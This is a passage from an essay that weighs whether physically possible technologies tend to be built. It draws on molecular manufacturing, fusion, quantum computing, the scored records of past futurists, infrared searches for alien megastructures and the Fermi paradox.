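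*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), written for Congress by a committee of the US National Research Council, warns that the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. For example, a cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 176 billion atoms. A machine that placed them two at a time and made one mistake per million placements would leave about 88,000 faults. Factories and living cells cope with faults by discarding bad parts before the next stage, so a molecular factory would need a way to find them.

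The committee concluded that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". People could calculate them in theory, but no experiments existed to test the calculations, and the committee recommended funding research that could lead to such experiments. That conclusion seems fair, since Drexler hadn't shown that anyone could run such a factory reliably.

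Laboratories have since begun to run the experiments. A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has done the most direct work. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that the company's researchers have removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms, placed carbon fragments at chosen sites and joined carbon to carbon by repeated mechanical operations. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) says that each fragment contains two carbon atoms and is placed on a silicon surface, but adds that Drexler's vision remains far from reality.

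These results show that positioning molecules can control at least a few strong chemical bonds without enzymes, but not that there are many reliable reactions. The gap in scale is also enormous. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single tool that placed a million two-atom fragments every second would take about 800 million years to make one. Drexler proposes using vast numbers of tiny tools at once, but someone would have to make those tools first.

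Drexler told Smalley that building a molecular factory would take several stages. Molecules that assemble themselves in liquid would form simple machines. These would give chemists limited control over reactions, which would help them build better machines. But the Nanofactory Collaboration, which promotes the idea, dates the first comprehensive description of a route to a working factory to 2025. That was 33 years after *Nanosystems* described such a factory.

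### Fusion power

Physicists settled the basic science of fusion early. Hans Bethe worked out the reactions that power the stars in the late 1930s, and the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In the mid-1950s the British engineer John Lawson calculated what a power plant would need. In its modern form, his condition for a deuterium–tritium fuel that keeps itself hot is roughly

nTτ > 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³,

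where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature (one keV is about 12 million kelvin) and τ is the time the fuel takes to lose its heat. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, researchers raised this product about ten-thousandfold, to within a small factor of the target.

Then progress slowed. The usual doughnut-shaped reactors hold their heat for longer when they are larger, so the obvious next step was to build a very large one. Thirty-three countries are building one, called ITER, in France. Its managers announced in 2024 that they plan to start running it on deuterium and tritium in 2039. Private companies are trying smaller reactors with stronger magnets.

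A different approach produced the first net gain. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity from the grid, so the facility recovered only about 1% of the energy it used, in the form of heat and radiation rather than electricity.

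A fusion plant that met Lawson's condition would still face problems that the condition leaves out. One is a shortage of tritium fuel. A reactor producing a gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, but the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, and half of it decays every twelve years. Each plant must therefore make its own tritium from lithium, and nobody has yet run a reactor that does so. Another problem is that fast neutrons, which carry four-fifths of the energy, gradually damage the walls. Engineers have to expose materials to such neutrons for years to learn how long the materials last.

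No fusion plant sells electricity in 2026. Binder leaves fusion out of his fast-growing power system because large facilities take a long time to build and fusion "remains speculative". Fusion also has to compete with solar panels, which keep getting cheaper.

### Quantum computing

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption then in use. Many physicists, including Landauer, doubted that anyone could build one. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called the large-scale machine a theorist's dream and an experimenter's nightmare. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and even slight contact with its surroundings disturbs it. Ordinary computers guard against errors by copying bits and comparing the copies, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum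 state, and measuring the state to check it would usually destroy it.

Shor had already found a way round the copying problem in 1995. His method spreads one *logical* qubit over several physical ones. The machine measures only whether neighbouring qubits agree, which detects an error without revealing the stored information. But the checking operations introduce errors too, so it wasn't obvious that adding more of them would help.

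Several groups proved in the next few years that it does help if the hardware is good enough. Their result, the *threshold theorem*, holds that if the error rate of each operation is below some fixed value, more checking can make the error of the whole calculation as small as anyone likes. In the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

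(p / p*)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, p* is the threshold (about 1%) and d is the width of the grid. If p is half the threshold, each increase of two in the width halves the logical error. If p is twice the threshold, each increase doubles it. The theorem assumes that errors are mostly independent, but it turned an apparent impossibility into a number for engineers to aim at.

Google got below that number in 2024. On its Willow chip, researchers compared grids three, five and seven qubits wide, and the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 at each step. The largest grid, which used 101 qubits, made an error in about 0.14% of its checking cycles. At the same rate of improvement, reaching one error per million cycles would take a grid 27 qubits wide, with 1,457 physical qubits for a single logical one. The simple formula also leaves out the bursts of errors that hit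 many qubits together about once an hour in a related test.

Newer machines are better but still small. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 trapped-ion qubits and gets more than 99.9% of its two-qubit operations right. Theorists have meanwhile lowered their estimates of how many qubits it would take to break a standard 2,048-bit encryption key. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million, which is still about ten thousand times as many as Helios has.

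### Why some of them advanced

Quantum computing has come further in thirty years than its early critics expected, and the threshold theorem seems to be part of the reason. It gave laboratories a target error rate, so they could measure their own and see how far they had to go. A clear target can't be enough, though, because fusion researchers have had one, the Lawson criterion, since the 1950s and still have no working power plant.

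The cost of the next step seems to matter more. Google could test error correction on 17 qubits, then 49, then 101, using much the same technology each time. Fusion advanced quickly while each new reactor was affordable, and slowed when the next one needed tens of billions of dollars and an international treaty. Molecular manufacturing had no agreed target and, for a long time, no small machine that would be useful on its own. Drexler warned that "uncoordinated science projects" would never produce a factory. This may be changing. The US Department of Energy's *Radical tool 3D atomically precise sculpting* describes a project that uses similar chemistry to make perfectly sharp microscope tips, which laboratories would want even if nobody built a factory.

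Customers matter too. Governments had a reason to fund quantum computing while the machines were still useless, because they feared that a rival would break their codes first, whereas a fusion reactor that produces half the energy it consumes has no buyers.

Three famous cases can't establish a general rule. None of these technologies has yet done what its supporters promised, but none has hit a permanent barrier. The cases support a forecast that people will keep getting closer to working designs as long as someone funds the work, but they are little help in predicting when people will succeed.

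### What physicists expect

Knowing that something is allowed doesn't make experts expect it. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, heard a student say that anything people can imagine, they can do. He wondered how common this attitude was, and in about 2012 he surveyed physics professors, graduate students and undergraduates at a handful of top-20 American departments. Do the Math's *Futuristic Physicists?* gives the results. For each of twenty technologies, respondents chose when it was more likely than not to happen: within 50, 500 or 5,000 years, eventually, or probably never. A last option was for things with less than a 1% chance. These are some of the professors' answers:

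| Technology | Think it will probably never happen | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars in wide use | 4% | within 50 years |
| Fusion power | 8% | within 500 years |
| Permanent colony on the Moon | 18% | within 5,000 years |
| Permanent colony on Mars | 22% | eventually |
| Jetpacks for daily travel | 64% | probably never |
| Travelling beyond the solar system to study the stars | 64% | probably never |
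| Visiting a black hole | 74% | less than 1% |
| Warp drive | 92% | less than 1% |

The professors had good physical reasons to reject warp drive. No known law forbids a trip to another star or a black hole, but most of them didn't expect either. Jetpacks already exist, so those who doubted them must have been thinking about cost, safety or whether anyone would want one.

Professors were more pessimistic than students on most questions. Murphy suspects they drew on their understanding of physics and their sense of what is practical. Some of his readers thought older people are simply gloomier or know more about markets. Another reader found it odd that the typical professor expected fusion and intelligent robots within 500 years but a Mars colony only after 5,000, which would leave at least 4,500 years with those technologies and no colony.

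The survey is weak evidence about dates. The median professor thought robots that can hold an intelligent conversation and do skilled housework could take up to 500 years, but software could do much of the conversational part well little more than ten years after the survey. It was also a small, informal poll of volunteers, and physicists have no special knowledge of what people will pay for. But it shows that people who understand the laws of nature well don't generally assume that something is probable because physics permits it, even with no time limit.

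### The case against settling space

Some critics think enthusiasts for space settlement make this mistake. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts and changed their minds while researching it. Nobody knows whether people can conceive and raise healthy children in Martian gravity, 38% of Earth's. Nobody has spent more than about three days on the Moon, and all the long stays in space have been in orbit, close enough to Earth to get help. Martian soil contains toxic salts called perchlorates, and the thin air gives little protection from radiation.

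A settlement would also have to recycle its air, water and food for decades. In the best-known trial, which began in 1991, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona. The oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. The Weinersmiths also worry about law, because a scramble for the best sites on the Moon could start a conflict between nuclear powers. They recommend working out the biology, ecology and law first, and then sending a large group.

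Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, is harsher in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Mars would be a hopeless refuge, because Earth was a better place to live than Mars even after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. He also thinks that visions of endless expansion serve the billionaires who promote them by making present problems look small. That may be true of some billionaires, but it isn't evidence about whether the expansion will happen.

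Murphy, also a sceptic, points out that people haven't found a workable way to undo a rise of 100 parts per million in the Earth's carbon dioxide, even with all the planet's industry, whereas making Mars habitable means remaking an entire atmosphere with almost no industry. Richard Heinberg goes further in Resilience's *What Futures Are Possible?* (2025). Citing Murphy, he calls space travel beyond a few interplanetary probes "physically impossible". Heinberg makes the reverse of the enthusiasts' mistake by treating a hard journey as an impossible one. Murphy's arguments about distance, energy and danger show that the journey is hard, but no law of physics forbids it.

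The critics are persuasive about the coming decades, but their evidence is much weaker for forecasts about the next million years. In 1800 nobody could build an aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, and people couldn't have worked out from that failure alone which one their descendants would have. To judge the long run, we need to know why something is difficult. Ignorance about pregnancy in low gravity is the sort of obstacle that research removes, and it doesn't affect Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because their self-copying probes don't depend on human pregnancy in space.

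Becker's comparison with the Earth is more durable, because it concerns what people want. If the Earth remains the nicest place within reach, most people may never have a reason to leave, however good their rockets become. But the Earth offers much less advantage to a machine that needs no air, and only one group would need the means and the desire to send such machines.

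## What past forecasts and the empty sky show

If things that are physically possible and wanted tend to happen, people who forecast on that basis should have been right fairly often, and older civilisations, if there are any, should have done things that astronomers can see. We can check both predictions, but neither check is conclusive. The forecasts that people have scored mostly look ahead about fifty years, while the argument sets no deadline, so a technology's failure to appear by 2000 doesn't refute it. Other civilisations could have had billions of years to act, but nobody knows whether any have existed.

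### Calculations that ruled out the Moon

Arthur C. Clarke, who had proposed the television satellite, collected mistakes in the opposite direction. His *Profiles of the Future* (1962) describes experts who declared something impossible before somebody did it. In 1926, for example, the chemist A. W. Bickerton pointed out that a gram of anything needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, and that a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. The explosive couldn't even lift itself, so he thought a shot at the Moon was basically impossible. Both figures were about right, but a rocket doesn't have to take all its fuel to the Moon, because it burns most of the fuel near the Earth and leaves the exhaust behind.

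In a more careful calculation in 1941, the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell concluded that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at launch to take one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. He found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed an inefficient route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would waste most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground.

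Because the rocket equation is exponential, Campbell's assumptions had to be only 2.8 times too demanding to make his result wrong by a factor of a million. If we ignore the weight of empty tanks, a million tons per pound corresponds to a total change in speed of about 21.5 times the exhaust speed, and one ton per pound to about 7.7 times. In 1969 Apollo 11 left the ground weighing about 2,900 tonnes and brought back a capsule of about 5 tonnes, roughly a quarter of a ton per pound.

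Clarke called these failures of nerve, because the experts had the facts and couldn't accept what they implied. He called it a failure of imagination when a vital fact was still missing. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms in 1933. In his experiments, firing particles at nuclei always took far more energy than it released. Nobody knew until the end of the decade that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons, which can split others. The first reactor ran in 1942.

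Bickerton had ruled out a projectile that carries all its explosive with it, Campbell had ruled out one flight plan, and Rutherford had ruled out one kind of experiment. None of them had found an upper bound, which would have covered every design. Clarke proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. His examples can't support that law, since he chose scientists who had been wrong. Physicists have also told many inventors that their perpetual motion machines wouldn't work, and the physicists have been right every time.

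*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, gives a more balanced impression, based on reading many old predictions rather than on a systematic survey. It argues that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists judge feasibility much better, unless they ignore known physics, but they expect things too soon. They are also poor at predicting long-term consequences and which feasible inventions people will buy. Others have tried to score old forecasts systematically.

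### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 that the judge couldn't see what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

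Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points to their remark that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between one to five and five to one. To be more likely than all of those, each of the hundred innovations on the main list would need a probability above 83%. So Kahn and Wiener seem to have been very overconfident.

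Accuracy also varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than about 50%. Albright thinks this is because computing's capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while its costs were falling. More people could therefore afford to experiment with it, which kept both trends going. Kay (1998) looks back at the same book in *The future is not what it used to be* and observes that projecting past progress forward from 1966 would have given too low a forecast only for electronics, and too high a forecast for materials, transport, medicines and ways of life. People still don't mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies. Physics permits undersea colonies as well as cheap computers, so a forecaster who asked only what physics permits would have had no reason to expect such different results.

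Albright's rule counts "not yet" as a failure, which is stricter than the argument from what physics permits requires. The four worst-rated forecasts show how different these failures can be. Two were about human hibernation, which nobody has achieved but which may still come. Another was about cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. The last was about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation, which the Soviet Union showed was possible before giving it up.

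### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a larger test. He wanted forecasters who had thought seriously about technology but weren't famous for having been right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. Arb Research, a consultancy, collected 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. It marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). It also rated the difficulty of each, from things everybody already knew to things no trend pointed to.

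Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table leaves out unclear cases except in the last column, which counts them as wrong.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Economy and culture | Technology, unclear cases counted as wrong |
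|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 | 48% of 23 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 | 43% of 196 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 | 35% of 40 |

All three did better at predicting what technology could do, with a combined accuracy of about 51%, than at predicting the economy and culture, where it was 35%. We would expect this if the first premise of the physics-permits-it argument is easier to judge than the second. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups of predictions may not have been equally hard.

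Some past forecasts were impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning to follow, and that people would be able to study documents and read books on telephone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did worst on the hard questions, getting one of 17 right. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" and thinks it at least shows that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless.

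It is hard to know how much these percentages depend on who scored the predictions. In a small check for *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found ten of the fourteen predictions that Arb had identified, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb did.

### Marking more strictly

Different graders can give the same forecaster very different scores. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with being right 86% of the time. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the list of predictions Diamandis had cited, gave credit only for those that came true as written, and counted four out of 59, or 7%. Luu (2022) graded Kurzweil as part of a review of Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick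 Dixon 10%, the highest score on the list. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too far ahead to score.

Luu blames these forecasters' habit of applying big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years, after which people could in effect keep postponing death. But life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which can't go on forever. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date to 2029.

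One futurist on the list, Jacque Fresco, used a method close to the argument from possibility and desire. In 1969 he claimed that we can predict the future by working out what values people will have and then asking what society they would build. But he assumed that they would share his values, and that computers and the scientific method would solve any problems in the way. Most of his predictions aren't due yet, and Luu found none that were right among those that are.

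He also objects to Karnofsky's reading of the science fiction writers. He argues that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb sometimes gave full marks for statements that hardly predict anything, such as one that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Both complaints seem fair, though he accepts that the three writers do much better than his futurists even if near misses count against them. But strict marking can give a prediction that was five years early the same zero as a nonsensical one.

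A high score doesn't prove much either. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That shows good judgement, but a forecaster who always bets against big changes will never predict one.

### Why the record is hard to read

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) describes a disappointing search for better evidence. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" some time between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Others are precise, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 (it had about 6.1 billion). But forecasters rarely said how confident they were, which makes their record hard to judge, since being right half the time is a good result at 50% confidence and a terrible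 one at 95%.

We also usually cannot tell how hard the forecasts were, because nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time. The forecasters had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check the results. Muehlhauser concluded that he had learned little of value from these records.

Some newer studies avoid part of the problem by choosing their questions carefully. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. The questions were about which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would run, both of which change, but slowly. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy faded faster where expertise hadn't helped even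 in the short run. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. Still, the results are some evidence that people can make useful forecasts about events 25 years away. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) likewise rates the accuracy of 1990s forecasts about 2020 as "respectably high".

Japan has the longest official forecasting record. Since 1970, its government has surveyed experts about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the next thirty years. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly, though most of those only partly. Some twenty years after the first survey, 28% of its topics had fully come true, and for the fifth survey the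 figure was 10%.

### Late, unwanted or impossible

For the argument from what physics permits, the reasons for the failures matter more than the percentages. These are some of the failures:

| Forecast | What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 (Clarke, 1949) | Only a handful of rovers have ever worked there | Timing |
| Nuclear explosives for mining and excavation by 2000 (Kahn and Wiener) | They worked, but governments gave them up | Demand |
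| Automated department stores by 2000 (Kahn and Wiener) | Feasible by 1998, but shoppers didn't want them | Demand |
| Many telephone lines in each home (Dixon) | Lines got cheaper, but people didn't want more of them | Demand |
| Human hibernation for months by 2000 (Kahn and Wiener) | Nobody has done it | Timing or possibility |
| People sent by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies (the designer Buckminster Fuller) | The reasoning was nonsense | Possibility |

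Few of the failures are clearly mistakes about what is possible. This supports the first premise less than it seems to, because a late technology looks the same as an impossible one until somebody succeeds. Someone who believes in human hibernation, for example, can always say that it will come eventually.

The errors about demand are more serious because waiting longer won't necessarily correct them. Dixon got the trend in costs roughly right but still misjudged how people would respond. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) reports that the historian Jill Lepore found something similar in a 1968 book of predictions about 2018. Most of the machines its contributors expected had been invented, but their consequences were "wildly different" from what people had anticipated.

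### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers can look for civilisations that have had much longer than fifty years. Freeman Dyson suggested how in 1960. He put humanity's power use at about 10¹³ watts. If it grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 3,000 years. Jupiter contains enough matter to build a shell around the Sun two or three metres thick, at twice the Earth's distance. Taking the planet apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in about 800 years. Dyson therefore expected an intelligent species to surround its star with collectors within a few thousand years of industrialising.

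The collectors would hide the star, but they would have to give off as much energy as they absorb, or they would keep getting hotter. A shell at twice the Earth's distance that radiates the Sun's output from its outer surface would settle at about 278 kelvin, or 5°C. It would glow most brightly in the infrared, at about 10 micrometres, which is roughly twenty times sunlight's peak wavelength.

That part of the prediction is reliable because it holds whatever the builders do with the energy, unless they store it or beam it elsewhere. The growth in demand is much less certain. The United States uses about as much energy today as it did in 2000, though its economy has grown by more than half.

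In the largest search, reported in 2015, Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies using infrared data from NASA's WISE satellite. They found no galaxy where a civilisation was turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the figure to be above 50%, and dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow. The astronomer Michael Garrett then compared the infrared and radio emission of 93 of the most suspicious galaxies. Star formation produces radio waves and infrared light in a fairly steady ratio, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. Most of the galaxies fit that ratio, which suggests their infrared glow is natural.

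If three in every 100,000 galaxies contained a civilisation above the 85% level, a search this large would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. So such civilisations are very rare, if they exist at all. But a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight could easily have gone unnoticed.

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for collectors around individual stars in our galaxy. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues compared about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years with models of stars with 10 to 90 percent of their light blocked. Their filters left 368 candidates. They then checked the images and found that 328 were blends with other objects, 29 had irregular shapes and 4 were in glowing clouds. The remaining seven were all small, dim red stars.

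The seven candidates soon looked less promising. Later in 2024, Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources very close to three of them and suggested that the extra infrared came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. By their figures, there are about nine such galaxies per million square arcseconds of sky, so more than a thousand of the five million stars should have one within three arcseconds by chance, far more than enough to explain the seven. In 2025 the same astronomers took sharper radio images of one candidate and found a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. Four of the seven have no known radio source, but dusty galaxies could still lie behind them, because many such galaxies are faint at radio wavelengths.

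### The argument in reverse

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from the fact that there are no aliens on Earth. He calculated that settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years if they never paused, or in about twice that if each stop lasted as long as the trip before it. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so an earlier civilisation could have had plenty of time to reach Earth. Hart argued that a lack of interest in travel could explain the absence of aliens only if it held for every civilisation at every stage of its history. He concluded that ours is probably the first civilisation in the galaxy.

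In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could explore the whole galaxy without sending settlers. Machines that copy themselves could do it in under 300 million years, with rockets not much better than ours, and the civilisation would need to pay for only the first few. Since there are no such machines in the solar system, he argued, no other intelligent beings exist in the galaxy. But nobody has searched the solar system well enough to rule out such machines. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, for example, would be invisible among the asteroids.

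Hart and Tipler both reasoned backwards from the assumption that agents will do what is possible and useful. They were so confident in it that, when they saw no sign of aliens doing so, they inferred that there were no aliens. Someone less confident could reject the assumption and still believe that aliens exist.

### Sharing out the blame

Bayes' rule shows how to divide the blame between these two explanations. Let m be the probability, before anyone looks, that an older civilisation exists in the region we search. Let r be the probability that the argument is reliable, meaning that such a civilisation would certainly have done something visible. Suppose that the two are independent and that our search would notice. We would then see something with a probability of rm. If we see nothing, the probability that the argument is reliable falls to

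r(1 − m) / (1 − rm),

and the probability that the civilisation exists falls to m(1 − r) / (1 − rm). If both start at 50%, both fall to a third. How much of the blame the argument takes depends heavily on m:

| Chance that others exist, before looking | Confidence in the argument after seeing nothing, from a start of 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

An empty sky counts heavily against the argument if we were almost sure of having neighbours, but hardly at all if we expected to be alone. It also counts for less if the search was weak. If astronomers had only an even chance of noticing neighbours, confidence in the last row would fall to 34% instead of 1%.

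For decades many scientists thought m was high. They used the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars by factors such as the fraction with suitable planets and the fraction of those where life begins. Using a best guess for each factor often gives a large number of civilisations. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that this method can be badly misleading even if every guess is reasonable.

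The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors of 0.1 each, so one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be about one in 10⁴³. If each factor is instead unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%. This is because a few small factors can make the product tiny, while the average comes mostly from rare cases in which the galaxy is crowded.

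Our real uncertainty is far greater. Nobody knows how life began, and its rate of appearing on suitable planets could vary by dozens of powers of ten. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges like these and accounted for the lack of any sign of other civilizations, they got a probability between 53% and 99.6% that we are alone in the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% that we are alone in the observable universe. The exact percentages depend on how wide they made the ranges, which is partly a matter of judgment. But however wide the ranges are, anyone who admits to not knowing how easily life begins must take seriously the possibility that there was nobody else to build anything. The empty sky therefore weakens the argument from what physics allows but is far from refuting it.

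There is another reason not to count the empty sky heavily against the argument. Suppose a civilisation 100 million light years away expands towards us at 99% of the speed of light. Its probes would arrive only about a million years after the first light that showed them setting out, so for nearly all of their journey we would see nothing unusual. If they had arrived long ago, we might never have evolved. Robin Hanson and three colleagues argued in 2021 that an empty sky is therefore less surprising, even if fast-expanding civilisations exist. Their argument doesn't help explain why we see no slow ones.

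The formula also treats reliability as all or nothing, but the argument could fail for one project and hold for others. A search for waste heat tests only whether civilisations collect starlight and use it now. It would miss civilisations that lie dormant until the universe is colder, and it might miss Hanson's frontier colonists, who leave most of each star's energy unused.

### Machines nobody should release

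The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a sensible civilisation would never launch his probes, because machines that copy themselves don't stop when they have explored enough. The 500-tonne replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg considered takes 500 years to copy itself, and about 118 doublings would turn a mass equal to all the stars in the galaxy into replicators. Travel would delay this a great deal, but not forever. Sagan and Newman argued that a sensible civilisation would also prevent anyone from building such machines for interstellar use, and severely restrict them at home.

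Tipler thought the builders could program the probes to stop copying themselves. But that program would have to survive many rounds of copying in places where nobody could correct it. Even near-perfect error correction wouldn't protect against a mistake in the original design, or against builders who didn't care.

Hart's objection to lack of interest applies to prudence too, since a single exception is enough to defeat the explanation. If each civilisation has a 99% chance of never releasing a probe and there have been 1,000 of them, the chance that none ever did is about 0.004%. With ten civilisations, the chance is about 90%. So prudence easily explains the silence if civilisations are rare, but the silence is also much less surprising in that case.

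Sagan and Newman answered that if the machines threaten everyone, the most advanced civilisations have a reason to hunt down and destroy any that others release, so not every newcomer has to be prudent. The hunters would have to watch the whole galaxy for billions of years, a project as ambitious as Tipler's, and do it without building anything we have noticed.
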